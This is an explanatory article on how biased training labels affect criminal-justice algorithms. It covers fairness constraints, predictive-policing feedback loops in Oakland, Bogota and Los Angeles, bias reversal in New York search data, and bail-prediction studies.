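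They also found a kind of amplification that developers can avoid. With too little training data, the usual training method gives too much weight to many weakly informative features. If most of these features point towards the same label, the model overpredicts that label, even when the two labels are equally common. Removing such features from an image model eliminated 95% of its prediction bias on one task, and generally did not reduce accuracy. More data would also help, so this bias can be blamed on either the training method or the shortage of examples.

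Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not report their model's average probabilities for each group, so it is unclear how much of their 0.1066 comes from applying a cut-off. Logistic regression software usually uses a cut-off of 50%. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) warns against using that default without thought, since fairness measures can be very sensitive to the cut-off.

### Can a fairness constraint correct a biased label?

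A fairness constraint is a condition that a model's predictions must meet, such as demographic parity, which requires the model to rate an equal share of each group as high risk. Critics say that such constraints reduce accuracy and endanger the public by leading courts to release more people who are dangerous. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this accuracy is measured against rearrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests less well may predict crime better. They conclude that a constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests, though they accept that it could overcorrect.

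The argument is sound as far as it goes, but their main test does not support it. They checked predictions for 1,244 people against whether each was rearrested. The ordinary model identified 210 of the 441 who were. The model with demographic parity identified only 20, because it rated about 98% of Black people and 99% of others low risk. It made the groups equal by almost abandoning the high-risk category, which is not a correction for biased arrests. (The article defines a "positive" prediction as high risk in one place and low risk in another, but only the second fits these results.)

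A different constraint, equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, worked better. The constrained model made 944 correct predictions, down from 952, and wrongly rated 27 Black people high risk instead of 96. But it also identified only 180 of the people who were rearrested, instead of 290. Overall accuracy hardly changed because these two effects nearly cancelled out, but a court more worried about missing reoffenders than about false alarms would prefer the unconstrained model.

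A third constraint, equal opportunity, has stronger theoretical support. It requires a model to accept the same share of people with good labels in each group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this constraint can recover the best model from biased labels under certain conditions.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each pass a skills test. In both groups, 40 of those who pass would do the job well, as would 10 of those who fail. Supervisors rate the men correctly but give half of the good women a bad rating. Only 20 of the 50 women who pass get a good rating, so a model that maximises accuracy rejects them all. Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of well-rated men and women. Accepting everyone who passes meets this constraint, because it accepts 40 of the 50 well-rated men and 20 of the 25 well-rated women,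 or 80% of each. Of the rules based on the test that meet the constraint, it also makes the fewest mistakes against the ratings, so the model learns the same rule it would have learned from accurate ratings.

That rule violates equalised odds because, among people with bad ratings, it accepts 10 of 50 men but 30 of 75 women, many of whom are good workers with the wrong label. The choice of constraint therefore matters, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested two that Blum and Stangl found less reliable for this purpose.

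The proof assumes that the groups truly succeed at equal rates and that the wrong labels fall at random among the members of the disadvantaged group who would succeed. Arrests do not fall at random among offenders, since they depend on the offence and the place. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends this work and notes that the best model under equal opportunity amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. A developer who used such a model would have to justify treating two people with the same score differently because of their race.

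Fairness constraints can do harm when the labels contain other kinds of error. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) describes two groups, one with accurate labels and one in which 70% of the negative cases are wrongly labelled positive. The same rule would classify both groups perfectly. But if a single model must find the same share of recorded positives in each group, the best such model finds only half of the positives in the group with accurate labels. The paper proposes a method that estimates each group's error rates and corrects for them, but no one knows those rates for crime.

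Corbett-Davies and Goel object to constraints on error rates even when the labels are accurate. If the groups' true risks differ, forcing their error rates to match can often leave every group worse off. A court might have to detain low-risk people in one group, or release high-risk people in the other, to make the error rates equal.

Whether a constraint helps therefore depends on the direction and size of the bias in the label. Lowering Black defendants' scores could make a general recidivism tool more accurate about crime, because drug arrests are skewed against them, but it could make a violence score less accurate, because robbery arrests are skewed in the opposite direction.

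## Predictive policing in Oakland: records that reproduce themselves

Developers usually train a recidivism score once, on old arrests, whereas a predictive-policing system keeps learning from new records. It uses past records to forecast where crime will happen. Police send patrols there and add what the patrols find to the records used for the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's outputs affect the data it later learns from.

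In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined such a loop in Oakland, California. They ran a published forecasting algorithm on police records of drug crime and compared the areas it picked with an estimate of where drug users lived.

### Drug records and drug use

To make that estimate, Lum and Isaac built a simulated population that matched Oakland's residents and combined it with a 2011 national survey that asks people about their own drug use. The estimated rate of use was much the same across the city, so the number of users in an area depended mainly on how many people lived there. But in the police records, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, whose residents are mostly non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

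The algorithm came from PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of this software, and it borrows from models of earthquakes. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast for area r at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

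Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and tᵢ is the time of each earlier crime on record there. θ is the average number of further crimes that follow from each one, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1 per day, a crime from yesterday adds about 0.045 to today's forecast, and one from ten days ago adds about 0.018. The forecast uses only recorded crimes, so a crime the police never learned about adds nothing to it.

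Lum and Isaac made a forecast for each square of a grid over Oakland for every day of 2011, then counted how often each square would have been flagged for extra patrols. Police would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Poor households would also have received a disproportionate share of the patrols. Yet estimated drug use was similar across races, and slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%, according to a summary by the American Mathematical Society.

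The formula does not include race. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with some other systems. But in a segregated city, location carries much of the same information as race.

These figures come from a simulation in which extra patrols find no extra crime. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the new records back into it. The forecasts for targeted areas then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

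One objection is that the survey estimate places drug users at home, while police may find them elsewhere. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This only partly answers the objection, since police may well stop someone for possession far from home. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong to account for a 200-fold difference.

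Another objection is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check police records against an independent survey, and almost no such check exists for burglary. But drug records are also among the most skewed that police keep. The simulation therefore shows what the algorithm does with badly skewed records, but we can't infer from it what PredPol did in any city that bought it.

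### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer sees a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose A and B have equal crime, but past police attention has left 60 crimes on record in A and 40 in B. Police make 100 patrols a month, and each patrol sees and records one crime wherever it goes. The table shows A's percentage of all recorded crimes under three rules:

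| Month | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the district with more records | Patrols in proportion to records, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 57 |
| 2 | 60 | 87 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 54 |
| 4 | 60 | 92 | 53 |
| 5 | 60 | 93 | 53 |

Under the first rule, 60 patrols go to A and 40 to B, so the records grow to 120 and 80. A's share stays at 60%, so A keeps getting 60% of the patrols however long the police collect data. The gap in the number of records grows from 20 to 120 in five months, which could look like increasingly strong evidence that A has more crime.

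This is the average result, and individual runs vary by chance. Ensign and colleagues show that with a single officer, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share usually ends up between about 50% and 69%. With only three red balls and two black ones, B has an almost one-in-three chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

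The second rule makes the bias grow quickly, because B gets no patrols and so no new records. This rule resembles PredPol's practice of flagging only the areas with the highest forecasts.

The correction is to discard some records of the crimes that patrols find, and a larger fraction where there are more patrols. Police keep each record from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and each record from B with a probability equal to A's share. In the first month, they keep 40% of the 60 crimes found in A and 60% of the 40 found in B, which is 24 from each. The original gap of 20 records remains, but it becomes a smaller part of the total as records accumulate, so A's share falls towards 50%.

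It also works when crime rates differ. If patrols see crime at rates λ_A and λ_B, and a share p of them go to A, the new records the police keep are in the proportion

λ_A · p(1 − p) to λ_B · (1 − p)p

The patrol shares cancel, leaving the ratio of the true crime rates. This works only if both districts get some patrols. If every officer goes to A, no weighting of the records can recover what happened in B.

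Without the correction, the loop can create a bias even when the first records are accurate. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. B should get about 52% of the patrols. But patrols in B find slightly more crime, which brings B more patrols, which find still more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the urn model, the officer eventually goes to B every time.

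Crimes reported by residents weaken this effect, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as patrols' discoveries, A's long-run share x satisfies

x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(1 + (1 − x))]

In each bracket, the 1 stands for residents' reports and the other term for patrols. With equal crime rates, x is 0.5, so the 60–40 split from the first example would eventually disappear. If B has twice as much crime as A, x is about 0.27. B then gets 73% of the patrols, which is much closer than 100% to the 67% it should get.

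Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the Oakland data. They took the two areas with the most recorded drug crime and simulated new crimes from the estimates of drug use, which implied that 57% of patrols should go to the first area. An urn model updated only on crimes that patrols discovered eventually sent every patrol to that area. They then ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times for a simulated year, and its forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs. When they filtered the records as described above, without changing the algorithm, the forecasts settled around the right share, though they were still noisy.

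All this assumes that a patrol is equally likely to discover a given crime in any district. If officers in A search people more readily, each patrol there will record more crime, and the correction will treat that as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime does not reflect actual crime.

### Bias in victims' reports

Sellers of predictive-policing software have an answer to the Oakland study. PredPol has said it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said they used crimes reported by victims. If crimes that police find on patrol never enter the data, the loop described above cannot start.

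But victims do not report crime equally everywhere. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studied the consequences using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims told the police.

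They simulated six years of crime that matched these figures and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They then trained a model similar to PredPol's on what remained, and each day had it pick the 50 square kilometres of the city with the highest forecasts.

A model trained on every simulated crime picked about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes picked only 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, which had the highest crime rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, it picked 126% of the correct number. An area of Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

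A much simpler model, which forecast crime from a weighted average of recent counts in each square, produced similar errors. This suggests that the bias came from the missing reports. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave roughly the right number of hot spots per district, but often in the wrong places, because the survey could not measure reporting street by street.

So reported crime is a biased label even without a feedback loop. The harm also differs from that in Oakland, because districts where people do not call the police lose protection. The direction of any racial bias is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. By itself, that difference in reporting would send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods, largely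 regardless of where police had chosen to look.

The simulation is better evidence about the effect of reporting than about any actual police force. Akpinar and colleagues generated the crimes with the same kind of model they later trained, which kept other errors small. They did not simulate patrols, and they compared districts instead of racial groups.

### The Los Angeles field trial

Only one of these studies observed real officers using forecasts. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department gave patrols a daily map with 20 target areas, each 500 by 500 feet. The map came from PredPol's algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a crime analyst on the others. Officers did not know which they had. The algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

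Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The percentages here come from their counts of Black, Latino and white people arrested anywhere in each division:

| Division and source of map | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, analyst | 11.5 | 68.9 | 19.6 |
| Foothill, algorithm | 10.8 | 69.2 | 20.0 |
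| North Hollywood, analyst | 14.9 | 57.4 | 27.6 |
| North Hollywood, algorithm | 14.9 | 57.5 | 27.6 |
| Southwest, analyst | 66.4 | 29.7 | 3.9 |
| Southwest, algorithm | 67.3 | 30.0 | 2.7 |

The racial mix of arrests hardly changed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. But most of these arrests were outside the target areas, where the map made little difference. Inside the target areas, police made 326 arrests on days when they used the algorithm, compared with 169 on other days. Brantingham and colleagues note that the algorithm's areas also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

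The racial mix of arrests inside the target areas did not differ significantly either, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In Southwest, 70% of the people arrested in the analysts' areas were Black, compared with 76% in the algorithm's. That difference could be chance or a real effect.

The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not greatly change who got arrested. It cannot show that the arrests were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues accept, because the analysts' maps may have been just as biased. It also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. It could not have revealed a slow feedback loop either, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any effect of the algorithm's patrols on the crime records would have influenced the analysts' later maps too. Akpinar and colleagues describe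 the researchers as affiliated with PredPol, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though randomising the days limits how much anyone could have influenced the result.

The trial and the Oakland simulation are compatible. Lum and Isaac used drug records, which depend heavily on where police look, while the Los Angeles algorithm used thefts that victims had reported. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if police switch to arrest data or to crimes where officers have more discretion.

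### Records, update rule and patrols

Lum and Isaac blame the data. They quote the saying "garbage in, garbage out", and Lum argues in the HRDAG answers that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland records. This is persuasive for their first result, in which Black people were targeted twice as often before any new data entered the system, because the disparity was already in the records. However, the researchers did not try another algorithm or another way of assigning patrols.

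It is less persuasive once the loop starts. In the two-district example, sending every patrol to the top district raises A's share of the records to 93% after five months. If the police had first cleaned up their files so that each district began with 50 crimes, they would have had to break the tie, and the district they picked would have had 92% of the records after five months. Keeping the biased files but changing the patrols would have left A's share at 60%. Adding the correction would have lowered it to 53%.

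Cleaning the first records therefore barely reduces the concentration in this example, although past policing would no longer determine which district is affected. If the "main driver" is the cause whose repair would reduce the bias most, it is the decision to send all the patrols to one place and learn only from what they find. But if patrols are assigned in proportion to the records, all of the bias comes from the original 60–40 split, and cleaning the records would remove it. The same biased data can cause nearly all of the problem or a small part of it, depending on how the police use the forecasts.

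An auditor who arrived in the fifth month would find 93% of the recorded crime in A and might reasonably report a severe data bias, but the system itself would have produced 500 of the 600 records. In a system that has run for years, much of the "bad training data" may have come from deployment decisions.

Other simulations suggest that the feedback loop and the algorithm are both partly to blame. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a 2022 study in which PredPol's algorithm produced clear hot spots from crimes spread evenly at random. No hot spots formed when the researchers removed the feedback. The researchers blamed the model, but Semsar and colleagues object that the experiment changed the model's input data, not the model itself. They add that having only enough police for ten areas could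 have caused the hot spots.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore, comparing PredPol's algorithm with simpler maps of past crime, which police have long used to find hot spots. PredPol's algorithm was fairer on average between Black and white neighbourhoods in most of the scenarios, but its bias usually grew faster. The bias could also reverse depending on the data, with patrols shifting towards Black neighbourhoods when the algorithm learned from aggravated assaults and mostly towards white ones when it learned from all crimes. Semsar and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model affect bias. However, they treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed the same reporting rate everywhere, so their results leave out the biases studied by Lum and Isaac and by Akpinar and colleagues.

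### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

In the US, rules on predictive policing vary by city. Santa Cruz, California, began using it in 2011 and in June 2020 became the first US city to ban it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). Oakland followed with a unanimous vote, as KTVU's *Oakland 1st to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance tech* reports. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) says one reason for the ban is that arrest data can encode racist policing. The ban covers forecasts about both places and people but exempts software that only maps past crime. Police could still create a feedback loop by sending patrols where such a map shows the most crime, as happened with the simpler maps in the Baltimore simulation.

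The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, calls forecasting where crime will occur a natural extension of hot-spot policing when the methods are disciplined and transparent, but describes the results of other uses of forecasting as more mixed.

Federal agencies are also forecasting which drivers to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme that scans records from number-plate cameras and flags vehicles whose journeys look suspicious. In September 2026, 404 Media reported, as quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. A feedback loop could arise here too if the agency retrains its software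 on what officers find in the cars they stop, since it would have no data on what was in the cars they let pass.

Police in Kent, England, took part in an early field trial of PredPol's algorithm. In August 2025, the British government announced that it wanted an interactive map of England and Wales, working by 2030, to show where crimes such as knife attacks are likely to happen.

The European Union restricts crime forecasts about people much more than crime forecasts about places. Its AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list place-based crime prediction as out of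 scope. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for systems that use location data to profile a person.

The ban would not cover an algorithm like the one Lum and Isaac ran on Oakland's records, because that algorithm scores squares on a map. Authorities could begin enforcing the Act's prohibitions in August 2025, but about six months later none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

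## Police searches in New York: when biased records do not produce the expected bias

In the Oakland simulations, patrols followed the bias in the police records, but biased decisions can also have the opposite effect. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove that if officers search Black people on weaker evidence than white people, an algorithm trained on the results of those searches can rate Black people as lower risk than if the officers had been fair.

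Their argument depends on selective labels, which exist only for people who received a certain decision. Police learn whether someone is carrying contraband only if they search them. Similarly, a bank learns whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them, and a college learns how students perform only if it admits them. Prejudice can therefore affect who has a label, even if every label is correct.

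### When officers know more than the records show

In Rambachan and Roth's model, X is the information in the records, such as the person's age and sex and the place and time of the stop. U is what the officer sees that is not in the records, such as nervous behaviour. R is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband.

An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. A prejudiced officer also gets an extra benefit, τ, from searching a Black person. This benefit can represent dislike or a mistaken belief. The officer searches someone if

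E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the probability that the person is carrying contraband, given everything the officer knows. If c is 0.10 and τ is 0.06, the officer searches white people who have at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband and Black people who have at least a 4% chance.

A developer then trains an algorithm on the people whom officers searched, using X and R but not U. For Black people with recorded characteristics x, the best possible prediction is

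E[Y | X = x, R = 1, S = 1]

where S = 1 means that officers searched the person. Rambachan and Roth's first theorem states that this prediction falls or stays the same as τ rises, while the prediction for white people does not change. So the more prejudiced the officers are, the more the algorithm favours Black people. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

Officers choose people who look suspicious in ways that the records do not show. The people they search therefore carry contraband more often than others with the same recorded characteristics, so an algorithm trained only on searches overestimates risk. Prejudiced officers also search many Black people who do not look suspicious. Most of these extra searches find nothing, which lowers the prediction for Black people towards the true rate.

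### The same searches with three different labels

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people with identical records. In each group, 500 people look suspicious, and 20% of them are carrying contraband. The other 500 do not look suspicious, and 5% of them are carrying it. That makes 125 people with contraband in each group, or 12.5%.

Fair officers with a 10% threshold search only the suspicious half of a group of 1,000. They find contraband on 100 of those 500 people, so the algorithm learns a rate of 20%. Suppose officers treat group A this way but apply a 4% threshold to group B. They search everyone in B and find contraband on 125 of 1,000 people, so the algorithm learns a rate of 12.5% and rates B as lower risk than A, even though police treated B worse.

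The developer could have chosen a different label. The table shows what an algorithm would learn about B, in per cent:

| What the algorithm predicts | If police search the suspicious half | If police search everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, learning only from people searched | 20 | 12.5 |
| Whether police search the person | 50 | 100 |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as carrying none | 10 | 12.5 |

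Prejudice raises B's predicted risk with either of the last two labels, and Rambachan and Roth prove that this holds generally in their model. The officers behave the same way in all three rows, so the developer's choice of label determines whether the algorithm copies their prejudice or reverses it.

Developers do use the labels that copy prejudice. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring algorithms often learn to predict human hiring decisions, and some medical algorithms treat a missing outcome as zero. The Oakland forecasts resembled the last row of the table, because a crime that police never discovered counted as no crime.

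The last row also shows that an error in one group's figure can harm another group. When police search everyone in B, its rate of 12.5% is correct. B looks riskier than A only because police missed a fifth of the contraband in A, which lowers A's recorded rate to 10%.

Bias reversal does not make an algorithm fair. With the label in the first row, a 15% cut-off would lead police to search everyone in group A and nobody in group B, even though the two groups behave identically. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting algorithm is fair. They claim only that it would have been harsher towards the group that suffers discrimination if it had been trained on fair officers' records.

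The argument also applies when prejudice produces fewer labels instead of more. A manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants may hire only the exceptional ones. The Black employees in the firm's records will perform unusually well, so an algorithm trained to predict performance will favour Black applicants, while one trained to predict whom the manager hires will copy the prejudice. By the same logic, if a college admits one group at a lower standard, an algorithm trained on its students' results may disfavour that group.

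### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their theorems on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police stopped and questioned people on the street and sometimes searched them. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013, and include the officer's reason for each stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". Rambachan and Roth hid this reason from the final algorithm so that it could serve as U. They used only stops of Black people and non-Hispanic white people.

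The records do not show how prejudiced the officers were, or what the people they didn't search were carrying. The researchers therefore kept only the stops that led to a search, and created different levels of prejudice by pretending that some of those searches had not happened. They did this in four steps:

1. On one part of the data, they trained a model to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband, using the officer's reason as well as the other information.
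2. In the rest of the data, they treated people below a certain estimated risk as if police had never searched them.
3. They lowered this threshold for Black people and raised it for white people, so that half the people always counted as searched but the Black share of them varied from 80% to 95%.
4. They trained new models on each version, without the officer's reason, and counted how many Black people were in the top half of predicted risk.

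As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer Black people were in the top half if the model learned to predict contraband using only data from people who were searched. More were in the top half if it learned to predict the search itself, or if it counted unsearched people as having no contraband.

This shows that the theorems work with realistic characteristics and a limited amount of data. It is weaker evidence about New York's actual officers, because the simulated officers behave as the model assumes. They rank people by a statistical estimate of risk and make good use of the information hidden from the algorithm, which real officers may not do.

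### Do real searches fit the model?

The most important assumption is that police record contraband without bias. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that this would fail if officers fabricated evidence against Black people or ignored evidence against white people. In the example, police could cancel the reversal by ignoring three of every eight finds in A, which would lower its rate from 20% to 12.5%, or by planting contraband on 75 people in B. Doing more of either would bias the algorithm against B.

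The New York records cannot rule this out, because they contain only what officers chose to write down. The assumption is more plausible for searches than for arrests, since a search either turns up a knife or doesn't. But an officer who finds a little marijuana can still let the person go and record nothing.

Bias reversal also requires officers to be good at spotting who is carrying contraband. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found little sign of this skill among Texas highway troopers. They compared troopers who stopped speeding drivers in the same places and the same times. Some troopers almost never searched anyone, while others searched 3% of drivers or more. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so their additional searches were about as likely to find contraband.

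The reversal would disappear if New York officers' hunches were uninformative. Suppose that in the example, 12.5% of the people in B who look suspicious carry contraband, and so do 12.5% of the rest. An algorithm that learns only from searches would then estimate a rate of 12.5% whether police search half of B or all of it. But if police search all of B instead of half, an algorithm that predicts whether they will search someone in B still raises its prediction from 50% to 100%, and one that counts unsearched people as carrying nothing raises its estimate from 6.25% to 12.5%. An algorithm can therefore copy prejudice even if officers' hunches are worthless.

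There is some evidence that New York was similar. Feigenberg and Miller cite a 2019 study of a police policy that led officers to search and frisk more people in certain parts of the city, particularly Black and Hispanic people. The share of searches that found something did not change. This suggests that the reversal could be weak in practice, though it is consistent with the theorem, which allows the prediction to stay the same.

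The assumption that police apply a lower threshold to some groups has better support. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) test for a lower threshold by checking whether police search a group more often and whether those searches succeed less often. Either result alone can mislead. For example, searches of one group may succeed less often under a single threshold if fewer of its members are almost certain to be carrying something. They prove that the two results together imply a lower threshold for the group, provided that its share of the people at each level of risk always rises or always falls as risk increases. This condition held approximately in the data they checked.

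They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. Group B in the example also shows both signs of discrimination, because police search everyone in it and their searches succeed less often than in group A. The low success rate that reveals the discrimination also leads an algorithm trained on searches to rate the group as low-risk.

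*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) analysed police stops in which officers were more likely to search Black people than white people, but searches of both groups found contraband about as often. An algorithm trained on those searches would therefore have little basis for favouring either group.

Two other complications matter less. The theorem still holds if officers make random errors in judging risk, as long as the errors are unrelated to what people are carrying and follow, for instance, a bell curve. The model also takes the stops as given, although prejudice can affect whom police stop. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) studies 723,553 New York stops by comparing those made in daylight with those made in darkness, when poor visibility should reduce this bias.

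A bigger difficulty is that the law may prevent a developer from using race as a feature. Leaving it out changes nothing if race can be inferred perfectly from the other features, but if it can be inferred only partly, the effect can be in either direction. Suppose the only recorded feature is the neighbourhood, and prejudiced officers carry out their extra searches on Black people in a mostly white area. Those searches mostly find nothing, which lowers the predicted risk for the whole neighbourhood, and most of the people who benefit are white.

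### Bail decisions in New York City

Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm can help by predicting who would miss court or commit a crime, but those outcomes can be observed only for defendants who were released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that release can also depend on whether a defendant can pay, because a judge may require money for release and defendants who cannot raise it may stay in jail. Poor defendants can therefore be missing from the data for reasons unrelated to their risk.

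The choice of label affects predictions about pretrial release differently than predictions about searches. Suppose half of each group looks reliable and misses court 10% of the time, and the other half misses court 30% of the time. If judges release everyone, an algorithm learns a rate of 20%. If prejudiced judges release only the reliable half of one group, it learns 10% for that group. Counting detained people as never missing court lowers that rate to 5%, whereas the equivalent choice for searches made the group look riskier. An algorithm trained to predict the judge's decision still copies the prejudice.

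Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants. If they had released the same number but used the algorithm's risk predictions to choose them, they could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, they could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

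The algorithm did not use race, and the racial mix of the people it would have jailed was close to the judges'. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried adding racial constraints. Each rule in this table releases as many people as the judges did, and all figures are percentages:

| Release rule | Reduction in missed court dates | Black share of jail | Hispanic share of jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0 | 57.3 | 31.6 |
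| Algorithm | 24.7 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Algorithm, matching the judges' racial mix | 24.6 | 57.3 | 31.6 |
| Algorithm, equal release rates by race | 23.0 | 48.8 | 33.2 |

Releasing every group at the same rate made the reduction only 1.7 percentage points smaller, so a developer could have made the jail population less unequal using the same data and the same predictions.

Kleinberg and colleagues based these figures on the assumption that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records. This could be badly wrong if judges see useful information that the records omit. For example, if gang tattoos predicted missed court dates and judges never released young people who had them, estimates based on the released young people would understate the risk of releasing the detained ones. The researchers therefore tested the extreme assumption that everyone detained by the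 most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court. The algorithm still reduced missed dates by 14.4%.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats a detained defendant's label as indeterminate, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what researchers can still learn about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when these outcomes are missing. Releasing more people would also reduce the problem. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses the New York data to study a policy of asking 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Such a policy would give developers outcomes for many defendants whom judges now detain.

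Judges' private information seems to be of little use. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, and its predictions led to better decisions than the judges' own. Departing from their usual pattern mostly made the judges' decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Since bias reversal requires useful private information, these results suggest that it would be weak in bail decisions as well.

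### Where the bail algorithm's bias comes from

The judges' decisions were biased. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to unequal treatment of people with the same risk of missing court or getting arrested for a new crime.

Testing whether an algorithm trained on these judges' cases would also be biased requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates this by comparing judges with different release rates. Because the courts assign cases to judges almost at random, the defendants of a judge who released everybody would give the true misconduct rate. No judge does, but the rate can be estimated by extending the trend. Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct from 26%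 of those released, judges who release 80% see 28%, and judges who release 90% see 30%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 32%. The paper's actual estimates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

They then trained an algorithm on released defendants, without using race. At the city's usual release rate, it recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 76% of the total 10.4-point gap in its recommendations. A simpler algorithm, resembling a widely used risk assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

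Most of the bias was in recommendations about defendants who would have misbehaved. The published estimates imply that the algorithm recommended releasing about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have behaved well, the racial gap was not statistically significant.

Selective labels made little difference to the measurement. If Arnold and colleagues had looked only at released defendants, they would have underestimated the 7.9-point gap by 1.2 points. This does not show whether missing labels caused the bias, a question they investigated in a later paper.

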